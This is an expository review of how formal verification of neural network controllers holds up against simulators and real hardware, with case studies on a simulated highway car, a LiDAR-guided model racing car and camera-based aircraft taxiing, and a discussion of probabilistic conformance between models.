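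Without the adjustment, the error bound held less often than guaranteed in all three cases. The enlarged reachable sets still contained every tested quadcopter run, even without the adjustment. They have to cover all starting states at once, so they are much wider than a single run needs. For the oscillator, they contained 95.9% of runs with the adjustment and 56.5% without it.

The guarantee is only as reliable as the value of τ, which is hard to find in practice. In their experiments, Hashemi and colleagues chose τ first, then adjusted the noise to stay within it, and used 300,000 runs to check. Nobody has 300,000 flights of a new aircraft, and anyone who did could compute the conformal limit directly from them.

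### Conformance between random systems

Total variation can also exaggerate a harmless mismatch. If M always outputs 0 and S always outputs 0.001, the two distributions have no outcome in common and their distance is 1, the maximum. Qin, Hashemi and colleagues (2023), in *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, therefore compare individual runs. Both models receive the same random input, such as a starting state or an unknown mass. If Y_M and Y_S are the resulting runs, and d is a distance such as their largest difference at any moment, the models are stochastically conformant when

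P(d(Y_M, Y_S) ≤ η) ≥ 1 − δ.

This is the probabilistic counterpart of the closeness between deterministic models described earlier, and it transfers requirements similarly. Suppose M keeps at least 3 m from an obstacle in 99% of runs, and the two models stay within 2 m of each other in 95% of runs. At most 6% of runs violate either condition, so S keeps at least 1 m from the obstacle in at least 94% of runs. If a proof guarantees that M keeps at least 3 m away in every run, S keeps at least 1 m away in at least 95% of runs.

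The transferred result is often too weak to use. Qin and colleagues tested two controllers for a simple car that had to pass through a series of target regions. The first met the requirement with a margin of 0.30, and the distance between the two controllers' runs was at most 0.71, each with 95% probability. The guaranteed margin for the second controller was therefore 0.30 − 0.71 = −0.41, which does not show that it met the requirement, although its directly measured margin was 0.11.

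Stochastic conformance limits how often two models differ by more than η, but not how large those differences are. Qin and colleagues therefore also define the non-conformance risk. One version uses the conditional value-at-risk, which at the 95% level is the average distance between the models in the worst 5% of runs. The models are at risk of non-conformance if this average exceeds a chosen threshold. If the average is at most 2 m, and M's margin averages 3 m in its worst 5% of runs, then S's margin averages at least 1 m in its worst 5%.

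The transfer requires that the risk of a sum never exceed the sum of the risks. A plain quantile doesn't have this property in general, although Qin and colleagues state that it does. For example, if two independent errors each occur in 4% of runs, the 95% quantile of each is zero. But at least one of them occurs in 7.8% of runs, so the 95% quantile of their sum is above zero.

Wang, Zarei and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems*, compare only how often the two models meet a requirement. Their models conform if, for every requirement φ in a chosen family,

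|P(M meets φ) − P(S meets φ)| < c.

Wang and colleagues applied this test to two published models of a Toyota engine control system, a detailed one and a simpler version that its developers made so that verification tools could analyse it. For each time t, there was a requirement that the air-to-fuel ratio reach its working range by t. They simulated both models with random noise in the engine speed and compared the distributions of the times at which the ratio reached that range.

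The largest difference between the two probabilities was close to 1, meaning that at some point in time nearly all runs of the simple model had reached the range and almost no runs of the detailed model had. The test needed at most 39 samples to reject conformance, even with a tolerance of c = 0.4. A proof that the simple model starts up in time would therefore be weak evidence that the detailed one does.

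When two models conform in this sense, the probability of meeting a requirement carries over from one to the other with an error below c. But Qin and colleagues object that the underlying behaviour may be completely different. If one simulated car crashes in 1% of runs because of rain and another crashes in 1% because of fog, their crash rates agree, but a failure found in one need not occur in the other.

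### When a search finds a failure

Falsification doesn't draw runs at random, so the share of its runs that fail doesn't estimate ε. If one run in 100,000 ends in a crash, a random sample of 459 runs has only about a 0.5% chance of including such a run. The engineer will almost certainly see no crash and can correctly claim that at most 1% of runs are unsafe. Falsification may still find the crash without contradicting that claim.

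For a guarantee that at most 1% of runs leave W, the effect of a failing run depends on where the run comes from.

| Failing run | Effect on the guarantee |
|---|---|
| starts in X₀, and all its residuals lie in W | the proof about M, the tool or the encoding is wrong, whatever the probabilities |
| has a residual outside W, under disturbances that the sampled distribution can produce | none, because the run may belong to the permitted 1% |
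| needs disturbances that the sampled distribution never produces | none, because the guarantee doesn't cover such runs |
| belongs to a group of runs that leave W and together have a probability above 1% | the guarantee is false |

A search can thus refute a probabilistic guarantee, but only if the failures it finds are probable enough. In the earlier example, two odd movements by the pedestrian, each with probability 0.1, together cause a crash. If the movements are independent and together always push a residual outside W, at least 1% of runs leave W, which disproves a claim that at most 0.5% do. With continuous disturbances, any exact run has probability zero, so the engineer must estimate the combined probability of all similar runs.

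Fresh random runs provide a more direct check. If at most 1% of runs leave W, about ten or fewer in a sample of 1,000 should do so. The chance of seeing thirty or more is less than one in a million. An engineer who saw that many would have to conclude that the original data were unlucky or that the two samples came from different distributions.

Qin and colleagues propose a stronger form of conformance for inputs that somebody may choose deliberately. With probability at least 1 − δ, the two models must stay within η of each other for all inputs at once. Their algorithm tests a grid of inputs and adds a margin for the inputs in between. For the simple car, with 25 cells of starting states and 650 runs per cell, the algorithm gave a bound of 0.825. At least 99.96% of runs from new random starts stayed within that bound.

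However, the algorithm's proof bounds the error for each input separately, which is weaker than bounding it for all inputs at once. Suppose that in every run the models disagree badly in exactly one of the 25 cells, chosen uniformly at random. Any given cell is the bad one in only 4% of runs, but every run has a bad cell. An adversary who must choose the starting state without knowing the noise finds the bad cell in 4% of runs, while one who knows the noise in advance finds it every time. The adversary in adaptive stress testing is even more powerful because it can choose the noise itself.

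An engineer who enlarges W to include such a failure must redo the safety proof, but the probability statement still holds because even fewer runs will leave the larger set.

Even a correct guarantee can be too weak for its purpose. A 1% limit on the probability of an unsafe run still allows an average of 10,000 unsafe runs in a million. An engineer would need about 4.6 million random runs without a failure to support a limit of one in a million with 99% confidence.

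## What happened when a highway controller was both verified and simulated?

A case study of a simulated highway car shows in detail how a proof and a simulator can disagree. The formal methods conference ABZ 2025 set the case study, which consisted of a written specification, a traffic simulator called highway-env, and several neural networks trained in that simulator. Prebet and colleagues built the model M from the specification, proved it free of collisions, and trained two new networks. Each new network completed 1,000 test runs without a crash in the kind of traffic it had trained in, but neither met the condition under which the proof applies. The researchers also found six differences between M and the simulator.

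### A proof without a time limit

The reachability tools described earlier follow M step by step up to a fixed horizon, such as 5 s. Prebet and colleagues instead used a deductive proof, which derives the safety claim from logical rules. Its core is an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, rules out a collision, and remains true after every pass through the control loop. The proof therefore covers trips of any length. The speed limit, car length and braking strengths are symbols in the proof, so it also holds for all values that satisfy a few basic inequalities. The theorem prover KeYmaera X takes about 15 s to prove the case of one car following another.

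Mismatch raises the same question here as it does for reachability, namely whether M could have produced the run that crashed in the simulator.

In M, the controlled car shares a single lane with one other car, and both drive at speeds between 0 and a limit V. The other car may switch at any moment to any acceleration between full braking and full throttle. The controlled car makes a decision at least once every T seconds, possibly irregularly, and the strength of its brake may vary. These allowances serve as the disturbance bound W. Prebet and colleagues proved one theorem for driving behind the other car and another for driving ahead of it, but they checked the networks only for driving behind.

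For that case, the main part of the invariant is

xₑ + vₑ²/(2b) + L < xₒ + vₒ²/(2B).

Here xₑ and vₑ are the position and speed of the controlled car, xₒ and vₒ are those of the car in front, and L is the length of a car. In M, the controlled car can always brake with at least b, and the front car brakes with at most B. If the inequality holds, both cars could start braking now, the front one at B and the controlled one at only b, and they would stop without touching.

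The network scores each of three commands (brake, hold speed, accelerate), and the software carries out the highest-scoring one. Prebet and colleagues used ModelPlex to derive which commands are safe. As long as the invariant holds, the car may always brake. It may hold its speed or accelerate only if it could still stop in time after doing so for T seconds.

In a made-up example, both cars are 5 m long and drive at 20 m/s. The controlled car brakes with at least 4 m/s², the front car with at most 5 m/s², and T is 1 s. Distances are measured from front bumper to front bumper.

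| Command for the next second | Distance at which it is provably safe |
|---|---|
| brake | more than 15 m |
| hold speed | more than 35 m |
| accelerate at 5 m/s² | more than 65.6 m |

A network that holds its speed when it is 30 m behind the front car breaks the condition. If the front car brakes fully at that moment, it stops after 40 m, with its rear bumper 65 m ahead of where the controlled car was when the braking began. The controlled car covers 20 m before its next decision and another 50 m if its brake is weak, so it crashes. With a brake of 5 m/s², it would stop within 60 m and avoid the crash. If the front car never brakes, there is no crash either. A forbidden command therefore causes a crash only when other conditions are also bad.

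### The first network

The first network has two layers of 256 neurons. It never crashed in 1,000 simulated runs with ordinary traffic, all of which started from states that satisfy the invariant.

Prebet and colleagues then ran NCubeV, a verifier that can handle squared terms like those in the invariant. It searches for every region of the input space where the network outputs a forbidden command. For two cars, it found 14,917 such regions in 3.6 hours and gave one representative input for each, which the team used to start simulations. The simulations produced 538 crashes with ordinary traffic, all of which the car could have avoided by braking, and 3,593 with a front car that braked as in an emergency.

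These crashes are consistent with the theorem, which covers only controllers that obey the condition, and with the 1,000 clean runs. By the sampling bound from the previous section, 1,000 runs without a crash show with 95% confidence that at most about 0.3% of runs with the simulator's usual starts and traffic end in a crash. NCubeV searches for forbidden commands regardless of how likely the situation is. Prebet and colleagues don't report how many runs they started from each region, so the crash counts can't be converted into rates.

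### Where the simulator and the model differed

| | Specification and M | highway-env |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | "brake" slows a moving car | "brake" lowers a target speed |
| Front car | may brake fully at any moment | rarely brakes hard |
| Brake of the controlled car | may be as weak as b | always has full power |
| Starting states | any state that satisfies the invariant | apparently only a small part of them |
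| Speeds | between 0 and V | occasionally outside this range |
| Motion | continuous | computed in time steps |

The commands, speeds and time steps can take the simulator outside M, so the proof doesn't cover the affected runs. Test simulators are usually richer than the verified model, but highway-env's traffic, brakes and starting states are more limited than M allows. These three differences leave the proof intact but hide failures from anyone who tests or trains a network in the simulator.

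The difference in commands had the most serious consequences. The networks supplied with the case study choose a target speed from 0 to 40 m/s in steps of 5, and a simple controller then brings the car to that speed. In the earlier example, a car at 10 m/s sped up after "brake" because the command only lowered its target from 20 to 15 m/s. The target would not fall below 10 m/s until the third "brake" command. In a talk about the study, Prebet and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which "faster" makes the car brake because the target is still below its current speed.

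M assumes the brake command is always safe. A monitor that checks only commands would approve "brake" while the car was speeding up, and a safety mechanism that overrides the network with "brake" could make things worse. Enlarging W wouldn't help, because M would have to allow a car to accelerate after every brake command, and no distance would then be safe. Prebet and colleagues instead switched highway-env to a setting where commands set the acceleration directly, and trained their own networks, so their results don't apply to the networks that came with the case study.

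The new setting can also cause errors. It should contain only the smallest and the largest acceleration, but if an engineer enters a longer list, the software uses the first two entries and gives no warning. Entering −5, 0 and 5 m/s² therefore produces a car that can brake but never accelerate.

In the simulated traffic, the front cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula developed to study congestion. Cars that follow it seldom brake hard, so the network had little chance to learn that they might. The network also trained with full braking power, although the specification allows less, so it could learn to keep distances that are too short for a weaker brake. In the example above, the car that holds its speed at 30 m would crash only if the front car braked hard and its own brakes were weak. In highway-env, the front car rarely brakes hard and the controlled car's brakes are never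 weak.

The evidence about starting states is indirect. The verifier found many starts from which the network crashed in ordinary traffic, yet 1,000 random runs produced no crash. Prebet and colleagues suspect the simulator draws its starts from a small part of the allowed range. Another possible reason is that the dangerous starts are rare.

### The second network

Prebet and colleagues then changed the training to remove some of these differences. They made 80% of the starting states satisfy the invariant. At every decision, a car had a 15% chance of starting an emergency brake, and once it started, it kept braking. They also set both b and B to 5 m/s², so that full braking power was always available in M as well. The new network had only two layers of 16 neurons, because the computation needed for verification grows exponentially with network size.

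| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes in 1,000 random runs, ordinary traffic | 0 | not reported |
| Crashes in 1,000 random runs, braking front car | 996 | 0 |
| Cars in the verification | 2 | 2 to 5 |
| Verification time | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Counterexample regions | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes found from them, ordinary traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes found from them, braking front car | 3,593 | 8,713 |

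In random tests with a braking front car, the new training cut crashes from 996 in 1,000 runs to none. The verifier still found thousands of situations in which the network makes a mistake, and most of the crashes that followed were avoidable. Prebet and colleagues see this as part of a wider pattern in which networks trained by reinforcement learning fail to learn worst cases that are rare in training.

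The larger crash counts don't show that the second network is more dangerous than the first, because its verification covered up to five cars instead of two and the counts depend on how the verifier divides the input space. The regions can differ greatly in size and in how often, if ever, a car encounters them. The verification with more cars also assumed that each further car ahead drives faster than the one behind it. Without this assumption, the front car might hit the next one and stop more abruptly than any brake could stop it, which M doesn't allow for.

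### Monitoring and shielding the network

An unsafe network can still drive safely if another program checks its commands. Prebet and colleagues tried two such programs on the first network. A monitor replaces every forbidden command with braking. A shield picks the allowed command that the network rates highest. Each entry in the table comes from 1,000 runs, all starting from states that satisfy the invariant. The reward is the simulator's driving score, and higher is better.

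| | Network alone | With monitor | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes, ordinary traffic | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average reward, ordinary traffic | 17.63 | 16.72 | 17.63 |
| Crashes, braking front car and weak brake | 99.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Average reward, braking front car and weak brake | 5.44 | 16.47 | 16.47 |

Both programs prevented all crashes, and the shield did so without reducing the reward in ordinary traffic. The shield held the speed in 6.3% of time steps, while the monitor never did because it can only accept the network's command or brake.

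Prebet and colleagues nevertheless had to loosen the shield's checks because of the mismatch. Such a shield normally restricts the network only while the surroundings behave as M predicts, because the proof identifies safe commands only in that case. A model monitor checks this by comparing successive states. In early experiments, highway-env deviated from M so often that the shield would have been inactive in most states. They therefore dropped the comparison and checked only whether the present state satisfied the invariant. Even this check needed wider speed limits, because the simulator occasionally produced speeds outside the range, which would have switched the shield off.

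This change weakens the guarantee. Prebet and colleagues write that the two programs provably avoid the crashes. But the theorem covers only runs that M can produce, and the relaxed check no longer shows that the simulator's runs are among them. The 0% for highway-env itself is a test result, with the same limit of about 0.3% as before.

### Crashes despite full braking

For the second network, Prebet and colleagues also tested whether braking would have prevented the crashes. When the car used emergency braking instead of following the network, it still crashed in 181 cases with ordinary traffic and in 40 cases with a braking front car. These crashes, unlike the network's own, seemed to contradict the proof, because a car that starts within the invariant and brakes should always stop in time.

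These crashes were caused by the way the simulator, highway-env, computes motion. It uses Euler's method, which treats the rate of change as constant within each time step. Prebet and colleagues named them Euler crashes and found that they disappeared with finer steps. In the example they plot, the cars collide at 10 steps per second but not at 100.

The braking car from the earlier example shows how the step size can determine the outcome. It again brakes from 10 m/s at 5 m/s², and throughout each step it moves at the speed it had when the step began.

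| Calculation | Stopping distance | Obstacle 10.3 m away |
|---|---|---|
| exact | 10 m | car stops |
| steps of 0.1 s | 10.5 m | crash |
| steps of 0.01 s | 10.05 m | car stops |

With this rule, a car that brakes from speed v with steps of length h travels about v·h/2 too far. If the front car also brakes, from speed vₒ, it overshoots by vₒ·h/2, so the final gap between it and a rear car that braked from vₑ is wrong only by (vₑ − vₒ)·h/2. With the rear car at 30 m/s, the front car at 20 m/s and steps of 0.1 s, this is half a metre. The Euler error can cause a crash only from starts with a safety margin smaller than that. This fits the low rates in the study, where braking failed in under 4% of the 4,852 crashes with ordinary traffic and under 0.5% of the 8,713 crashes with a braking front car.

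The study reports fewer Euler crashes when the front car brakes fully than with ordinary traffic, and it gives no reason. This is puzzling because a fully braking front car is the worst case in M, so one would expect at least as many crashes.

With finer steps, the network still crashed in almost all cases where the Euler crash under braking disappeared. It isn't clear whether this applies to all of the network's crashes or only to the 221 cases in which braking had also failed. In those cases, at least, the coarse simulation wrongly showed braking ending in a crash, but its results for the network mostly held up.

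Euler crashes also limit what a shield can achieve in a coarse simulation, because a shield that can only brake, hold speed or accelerate has no better option if immediate braking fails. An engineer can shorten the steps, which takes more computing time, or use a better rule. For example, moving the car by the average of its old and new speed gives exactly 10 m in the table's case. The engineer can also widen M. At up to 40 m/s with steps of 0.1 s, the braking error of the simple rule is about 2 m, so adding 2 m to the car length L would cover it. The proof would not have to change, because L is a symbol in it.

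M can also differ from the controller because a proof usually treats the network's calculations as exact, while the car's computer rounds them. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) addresses this problem for networks whose safety must hold indefinitely.

### Which model was at fault?

Prebet and colleagues blame the simulator because it violates the specification. They conclude that highway-env, as it stands, is not a reliable basis for training safe networks to control cars. But they concede that the simulator is not always at fault, and ask whether they were right to change the meaning of the commands or should have built an entirely different M.

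The simulator's clearest fault is its time steps. Shorter steps bring a simulation closer to the exact solution of its own equations, so a crash that disappears when the steps are shortened was a numerical error. The simulator's commands and brake strength contradict the written specification, but that makes them wrong only if the goal is to build the specified car. If a manufacturer had already chosen target speeds for the real car, the simulator would be right and M would need the target speed as an additional variable. "Brake" would then no longer be safe in every state that satisfies the present invariant, and the proof would have to be redone from the start.

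The traffic is harder to judge. Real drivers also rarely brake hard, so the Intelligent Driver Model may reproduce ordinary highway traffic better than M does. But it is the wrong choice for a safety claim that must hold when someone does brake hard. The study compared neither M nor highway-env with a real car, so it can't show which is closer to a real car.

A proof can also succeed because M itself is wrong. Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues examine two modelling errors in differential dynamic logic, the logic used in the highway proof, and warn that such errors can lead an engineer to prove a faulty controller safe. In a made-up example, an engineer lists "the cars do not overlap" among the conditions under which motion in M may continue. Every run of M then ends just before a collision, so the proof succeeds for any controller, including one that always accelerates. KeYmaera X would accept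 this proof because it is correct for the model as written, but a crash in even a crude simulator would reveal the error.

Other researchers can check most of these judgements themselves, because the team published the proofs and experiments as Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's *LS-Lab/Verified-Neural-Highway-Control* (2025).

### Other work on highway driving

In *On The Road Again (Safely)*, Betancourt and Castiglioni (2025) described both the controlled vehicle and the surrounding traffic in one language, Stark, which avoided a gap between two models. They then used statistical model checking, which infers a model's properties from random runs, to analyse how well the vehicle's safety withstands disturbances. This analysis needs no second simulator, but its results still depend on how well the single model represents real traffic.

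In *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues added an enforcer to the networks supplied for the ABZ case study. The enforcer is a program that replaces the network's command with "slower" whenever the gap to the front car falls below a safe distance. The formula for this distance assumes that the car accelerates fully until its next decision. In the example with both cars at 20 m/s, it gives 65.6 m, the same as the last row of the table. The enforcer therefore slows the car at many distances where Prebet and colleagues' condition would still let it hold its speed.

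Bombarda and colleagues used a model checker, a program that examines all behaviours of a formal model, to prove that the enforcer always issues "slower" when the gap is too small. The proof doesn't model how the car responds to the command, so the dispute over the meaning of "brake" doesn't affect it. For the same reason, the proof doesn't establish that the car slows down in time, which only the simulations address.

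Without the enforcer, the car crashed in 210 of 400 runs, each lasting up to 100 simulated seconds. With it, the car crashed once in 800 runs. The difference is this large mainly because 200 of the 210 crashes came from networks that the organisers had deliberately trained to crash. The ordinary networks crashed in 10 of 200 runs without the enforcer, always on a three-lane road, and in none of 400 runs with it.

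Some of the clean runs are also weak evidence of safety. With the most cautious version of the enforcer, the ordinary network covered only about 80 m in 100 s. The enforcer slowed the car until no other vehicle was in range. It then stopped intervening, and the network brought the car to a standstill.

The single crash with the enforcer happened because the car's input left out the nearest vehicle in its own lane, not because of any of the six differences above. The input listed only the four closest vehicles ahead across all three lanes, so that vehicle did not appear until the car overtook another one. The car made one decision per second, and by the time the vehicle appeared, it was too late to stop. With two decisions per second, the same network and enforcer had no crash in 100 runs, though Bombarda and colleagues acknowledge that rare failures may remain.

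## What happens when the sensor model is wrong?

The networks in the highway study received positions and speeds as numbers, so M needed no model of a camera or a laser scanner. A controller that works from raw measurements requires a sensor model, because the proof has to establish what measurements the network will receive in every state the car can reach. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, proved controllers of this kind safe in a model of a hallway, then used them to drive a small racing car in a real hallway of the same dimensions. The car avoided the walls in 109 of 120 runs with most of the reflective surfaces covered, but in 72 of 120 with the surfaces exposed.

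### The car, the scanner and the proof

The F1/10 car is one tenth the size of a real racing car. It drives through hallways with right-angled turns at constant throttle, and the network only steers. M has four state variables, namely the position (x, y), the speed v and the heading θ:

x′ = v·cos θ, y′ = v·sin θ, v′ = 1.633·(2.4 − v), θ′ = v·tan δ / 0.45

The steering angle δ is at most 15° to either side, and the axles are 0.45 m apart. The model is kinematic, so it describes the geometry of rolling wheels and leaves out tyre forces. The car's speed approaches 2.4 m/s. At that speed, a right-angled turn takes at least 1.1 s, or 11 steering commands at ten per second.

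The only sensor is a LiDAR, which sends out laser rays in many directions and measures how far each one travels before it hits something. In M, the readings contain no noise, and a wall at distance d gives the reading d/cos φ for a ray at an angle φ to the perpendicular. The angles of the corners determine which wall each ray hits, and a ray that hits nothing within 5 m reads 5 m.

Even without noise, some ray readings are hard to bound. If the wall is 0.75 m away, a ray at 80° to the perpendicular reads 4.32 m and one at 81° reads 4.79 m. If the car's heading is uncertain by one degree, this reading is uncertain by almost half a metre, while the reading of a ray that hits the wall head-on is uncertain by a tenth of a millimetre. It can also be unclear which wall a ray hits, so the tool must follow each possibility separately.

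In the proof, the car starts anywhere in a 20 cm range in the middle of the hallway and drives for 7 s, which takes it around one turn. It must never come within 0.3 m of a wall. The verification tool, Verisig, rewrites the network as a system of differential equations with switches, combines it with the model of the car, and computes reachable sets for the combined system. Ivanov and colleagues split the starting range into 0.5 cm pieces and, where the proof failed, into 0.2 or 0.1 cm pieces.

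The scanner has 1,081 rays, but most of the networks received only 21. Verisig completed the proof for ten of the twelve 21-ray networks, averaging one to six hours per piece. It verified 98 of 100 pieces for a network with 41 rays and did not finish for any network with 61.

These limits date from 2020. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) verified a braking controller that receives images of 32 by 32 pixels, or 1,024 values. The comparison with 41 rays is loose, because a neural network generates their images and doesn't have to determine which wall each ray hits.

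### The same controllers in a real hallway

Ivanov and colleagues checked the scanner model by comparing its predictions with scans from a stationary car. More than 90% of the rays that came back normally were within 5 cm of the prediction, and the larger errors probably came from measuring the car's heading inaccurately. The main problem was that a shiny surface can deflect a ray so that it never returns, and the scanner then registers no obstacle.

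Each of the twelve networks drove ten times in each version of the hallway. Six were trained with DDPG, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and six with TD3, a later variant designed to make training more stable.

| Training algorithm | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces exposed |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 54 of 60 | 22 of 60 |
| TD3 | 55 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Both | 109 of 120 | 72 of 120 |

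A run counted as safe if the car didn't hit a wall. The proved requirement is stricter, since a car that passed 5 cm from a wall would violate it and still count as safe. The number of runs that met the proved requirement may therefore be lower than the number of safe runs in the table.

The verified controllers crashed in 10 of their 100 runs even with the surfaces covered. Ivanov and colleagues attribute these crashes to rays that still went missing, which M doesn't allow, so the crashes don't contradict the proof. Strictly speaking, the proof covers none of the real runs, because even a 1 cm error in one reading is outside an M with exact readings.

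### Did the proof predict safe driving?

Ivanov and colleagues write that verification was strongly correlated with safe performance when the hallway resembled the model. This correlation is based on a comparison with only two unverified controllers.

| Result of the verification | Networks | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces exposed | Exposed, DDPG networks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
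| proof with 0.5 cm pieces | 7 | 64 of 70 | 52 of 70 | 2 of 10 |
| proof with 0.2 cm pieces | 3 | 26 of 30 | 12 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| no proof within the time limit | 2 | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

With the surfaces covered, the verified networks were safe in 90 of 100 runs and the unverified ones in 19 of 20. The data therefore show no advantage for verification, but they don't rule one out. If runs are independent and equally likely to be safe, 19 safe runs out of 20 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 75% to 99.9% (at 95% confidence).

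With the surfaces exposed, verified networks were safe in 64 of 100 runs and unverified networks in 8 of 20, but each network was run ten times, so the runs are not independent tests of whether verification helps. One of the two unverified networks was safe in 8 runs and the other in none. Of the 66 possible pairs among the twelve networks, 13 have eight or fewer safe runs in total, so two networks picked at random would do this badly about 20% of the time.

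Ivanov and colleagues also use the size of the pieces as an indicator. If a proof succeeds only with very small pieces, the network probably reacts strongly to small changes in its input. The seven networks verified with 0.5 cm pieces were safe in 74% of the exposed runs, and the others in only 40%. But six of the seven were trained with TD3, and every other network was trained with DDPG. Among the DDPG networks, the one that was easiest to verify was safe less often than the average of the rest.

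The data therefore can't separate the effects of piece size and training algorithm. TD3 may produce smoother networks, which would be easier to verify and less sensitive to missing rays. An easy proof would then be a sign of a robust controller, even though the proof doesn't cover the faults.

### Why a missing ray is not a small disturbance

In a made-up example, the car is in the middle of a hallway 1.5 m wide, so a ray pointing straight to the left should read 0.75 m. If a metal door deflects the ray, the scanner reads 5 m. This 4.25 m error is 85 times the 5 cm that most normal rays stay within. An opening on the left would give the same reading, so the network may steer towards the door.

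An engineer can add such faults to M in several ways.

| Model of the faults | What the result covers | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| every reading may be wrong by up to a fixed amount | small errors in all rays | an amount large enough for a missing ray makes the readings useless |
| any pattern from a fixed list may occur in each scan | the worst sequence of listed patterns | many cases to check, and perhaps no safe controller |
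| faults occur at random | the share of runs that fail | the result depends on the assumed probabilities |
| a trained network predicts the faults from the car's position | the surfaces in one known place | the proof leaves out any fault that the network doesn't predict |

Bounded noise is the easiest sensor error model for a reachability tool to handle. But if every reading may be up to 4.25 m too long, M includes every scan within that bound, even those that show no walls, and no controller can steer safely on such readings.

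A list of fault patterns treats each ray as either correct or missing, which excludes the values in between. If up to five of the 21 rays may be missing, there are 27,896 patterns per scan. If the only possible fault is the loss of five neighbouring rays, there are 18, including the scan without a fault. Even then, three scans in a row allow 5,832 combinations. A tool can reduce the number by drawing one box around all the results, but this enlarges the reachable set.

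The list may also include sensor errors that no controller can handle. Yang and Ozay let an adversary choose sensor noise and data loss from a fixed set, and they give an example with six states. Two of the states can produce the same first observation but require opposite commands, so every controller fails from at least one of those two. In the hallway, five missing rays on the right could mean a turn or a shiny door just before the turn, and a network that sees one scan at a time can't tell which. Ivanov and colleagues suggest networks with memory as a possible remedy.

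In simulation, Ivanov and colleagues removed five randomly chosen rays near the turn, a pattern similar to one they had seen in a real crash. Because the faults were random, the results they report for four networks are statistical.

| Network | Safe runs in simulation with five missing rays | Safe runs in the real hallway, surfaces exposed |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 neurons per layer, no. 1 | 24% | 0 of 10 |
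| DDPG, 128 neurons per layer, no. 2 | 51% | 4 of 10 |
| TD3, 64 neurons per layer, no. 1 | 75% | 9 of 10 |
| TD3, 128 neurons per layer, no. 1 | 83% | 9 of 10 |

The simulation separated the two fragile networks from the two robust ones, although all four have a proof. This is fairly good evidence that missing rays caused the real crashes. But the fault pattern came from the same series of experiments, so the result isn't an independent prediction. Ivanov and colleagues also tried to train a network that could cope with such faults, but the algorithms they used failed.

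Reflections are not independent from scan to scan, because a metal door stays in place and may deflect the same rays every time the car passes. If one scan in ten were bad, independently of the others, the probability that five given scans in a row would all be bad would be only 1 in 100,000. With repeated reflections, it could be much higher.

In *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) take a probabilistic approach to the same car. They simulate it with random noise, use the worst runs to estimate the risk and, like Qin and colleagues, add an allowance for the distance between simulated and real runs. This works well if simulated and real runs stay close, but a few missing rays can make the difference between clearing the corner and hitting the wall, and the allowance then becomes large.

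### A learned model of the missing rays

Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, used the recordings from the 2020 experiments to train a network that predicts which rays go missing at each position and heading. M sets those rays to the maximum range and keeps the geometric reading for the rest. A network that generated the readings directly would do worse because its output changes continuously, so to go from 0.75 m to 5 m it would have to produce every value in between.

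The model used in the proof predicted every ray correctly in 87% of the recorded scans. In a 7 s run with 70 scans, about nine would therefore contain at least one wrong ray, and a proof based on this model doesn't cover them. Two larger networks reached 98% and 100%, but they were probably too large for Verisig. All these figures come from the training data, because 115 recorded runs were too few to set some aside for testing.

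Waite and colleagues also compared crashes in simulation with crashes in the real hallway.

| Network | Safe in simulation with learned faults | Safe in the real hallway (2020 results) |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 neurons, no. 3 | 88% | 8 of 10 |
| TD3, 64 neurons, no. 2 | 92% | 9 of 10 |
| TD3, 128 neurons, no. 2 | 98% | 5 of 10 |
| DDPG, 128 neurons, no. 3 | 29% | 0 of 10 |

For the third network, Waite and colleagues give the real result as 90%, but the original paper reports 5 of 10. If the original figure is right, the learned model almost completely missed the problem with this network. The other three rows agree reasonably well. The two DDPG networks are the ones Verisig failed to verify in 2020, although the later paper describes all four as verified.

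To obtain a proof despite the faults, Waite and colleagues placed another network in front of the controller to restore the missing readings. They then used Verisig to prove that the car gets around the turn safely from anywhere in the 20 cm range. This required 8,236 separate proofs, averaging three hours each. They left a test on the real car for later work, so the study does not show whether the repaired controller crashes less often.

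### Replacing the camera with an image generator

A generative network replaces the geometric formula as the model of the taxiing aircraft's camera. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, trained such a network on 10,000 images from the flight simulator X-Plane, all taken along the same 200 m of runway. The network takes the aircraft's position and heading as inputs, plus two latent variables that account for differences between images taken in the same state. Connecting it to the controller produces a single network with four inputs, which existing tools can verify.

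Katz and colleagues divided the possible states into 16,384 cells and proved that the aircraft stays on the runway if it starts there with a reasonably small heading error. They also proved that it reaches the area near the centre line within 16 s. The proof covers only images that the image generator can produce. One of their generators produced only views from between the painted dashes of the centre line, so a proof using it would not have covered an aircraft passing a dash.

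For each training image, they therefore computed the closest image the generator could produce in the same state. They measured closeness by the Euclidean distance between pixel values, where turning one pixel from white to black gives a distance of 1. The generator used in the proof came much closer to the training images than the one that missed the dashes. The aircraft also followed similar paths with simulator images and generated ones from nine starting positions.

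This comparison doesn't show that the proof holds for the simulator's images. The proof doesn't use the measured distances, and a small distance doesn't guarantee a small steering error. A distance of 1 could also mean that all 128 pixels changed by 0.09, and the controller may react quite differently to that than to one changed pixel. Waite and colleagues therefore compare how the controller responds to the two kinds of image. In their camera example, a car on a hill, the position estimates from real and generated images differed by at most 0.09, or 5% of the range. They didn't include this error in their proof either.

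The range chosen for the latent variables also affects the proof. Katz and colleagues found that extreme values often produced distorted images, so they narrowed the range of both variables from [−1, 1] to [−0.8, 0.8]. The variables have no physical meaning, so it is hard to say what weather or lighting this excludes.

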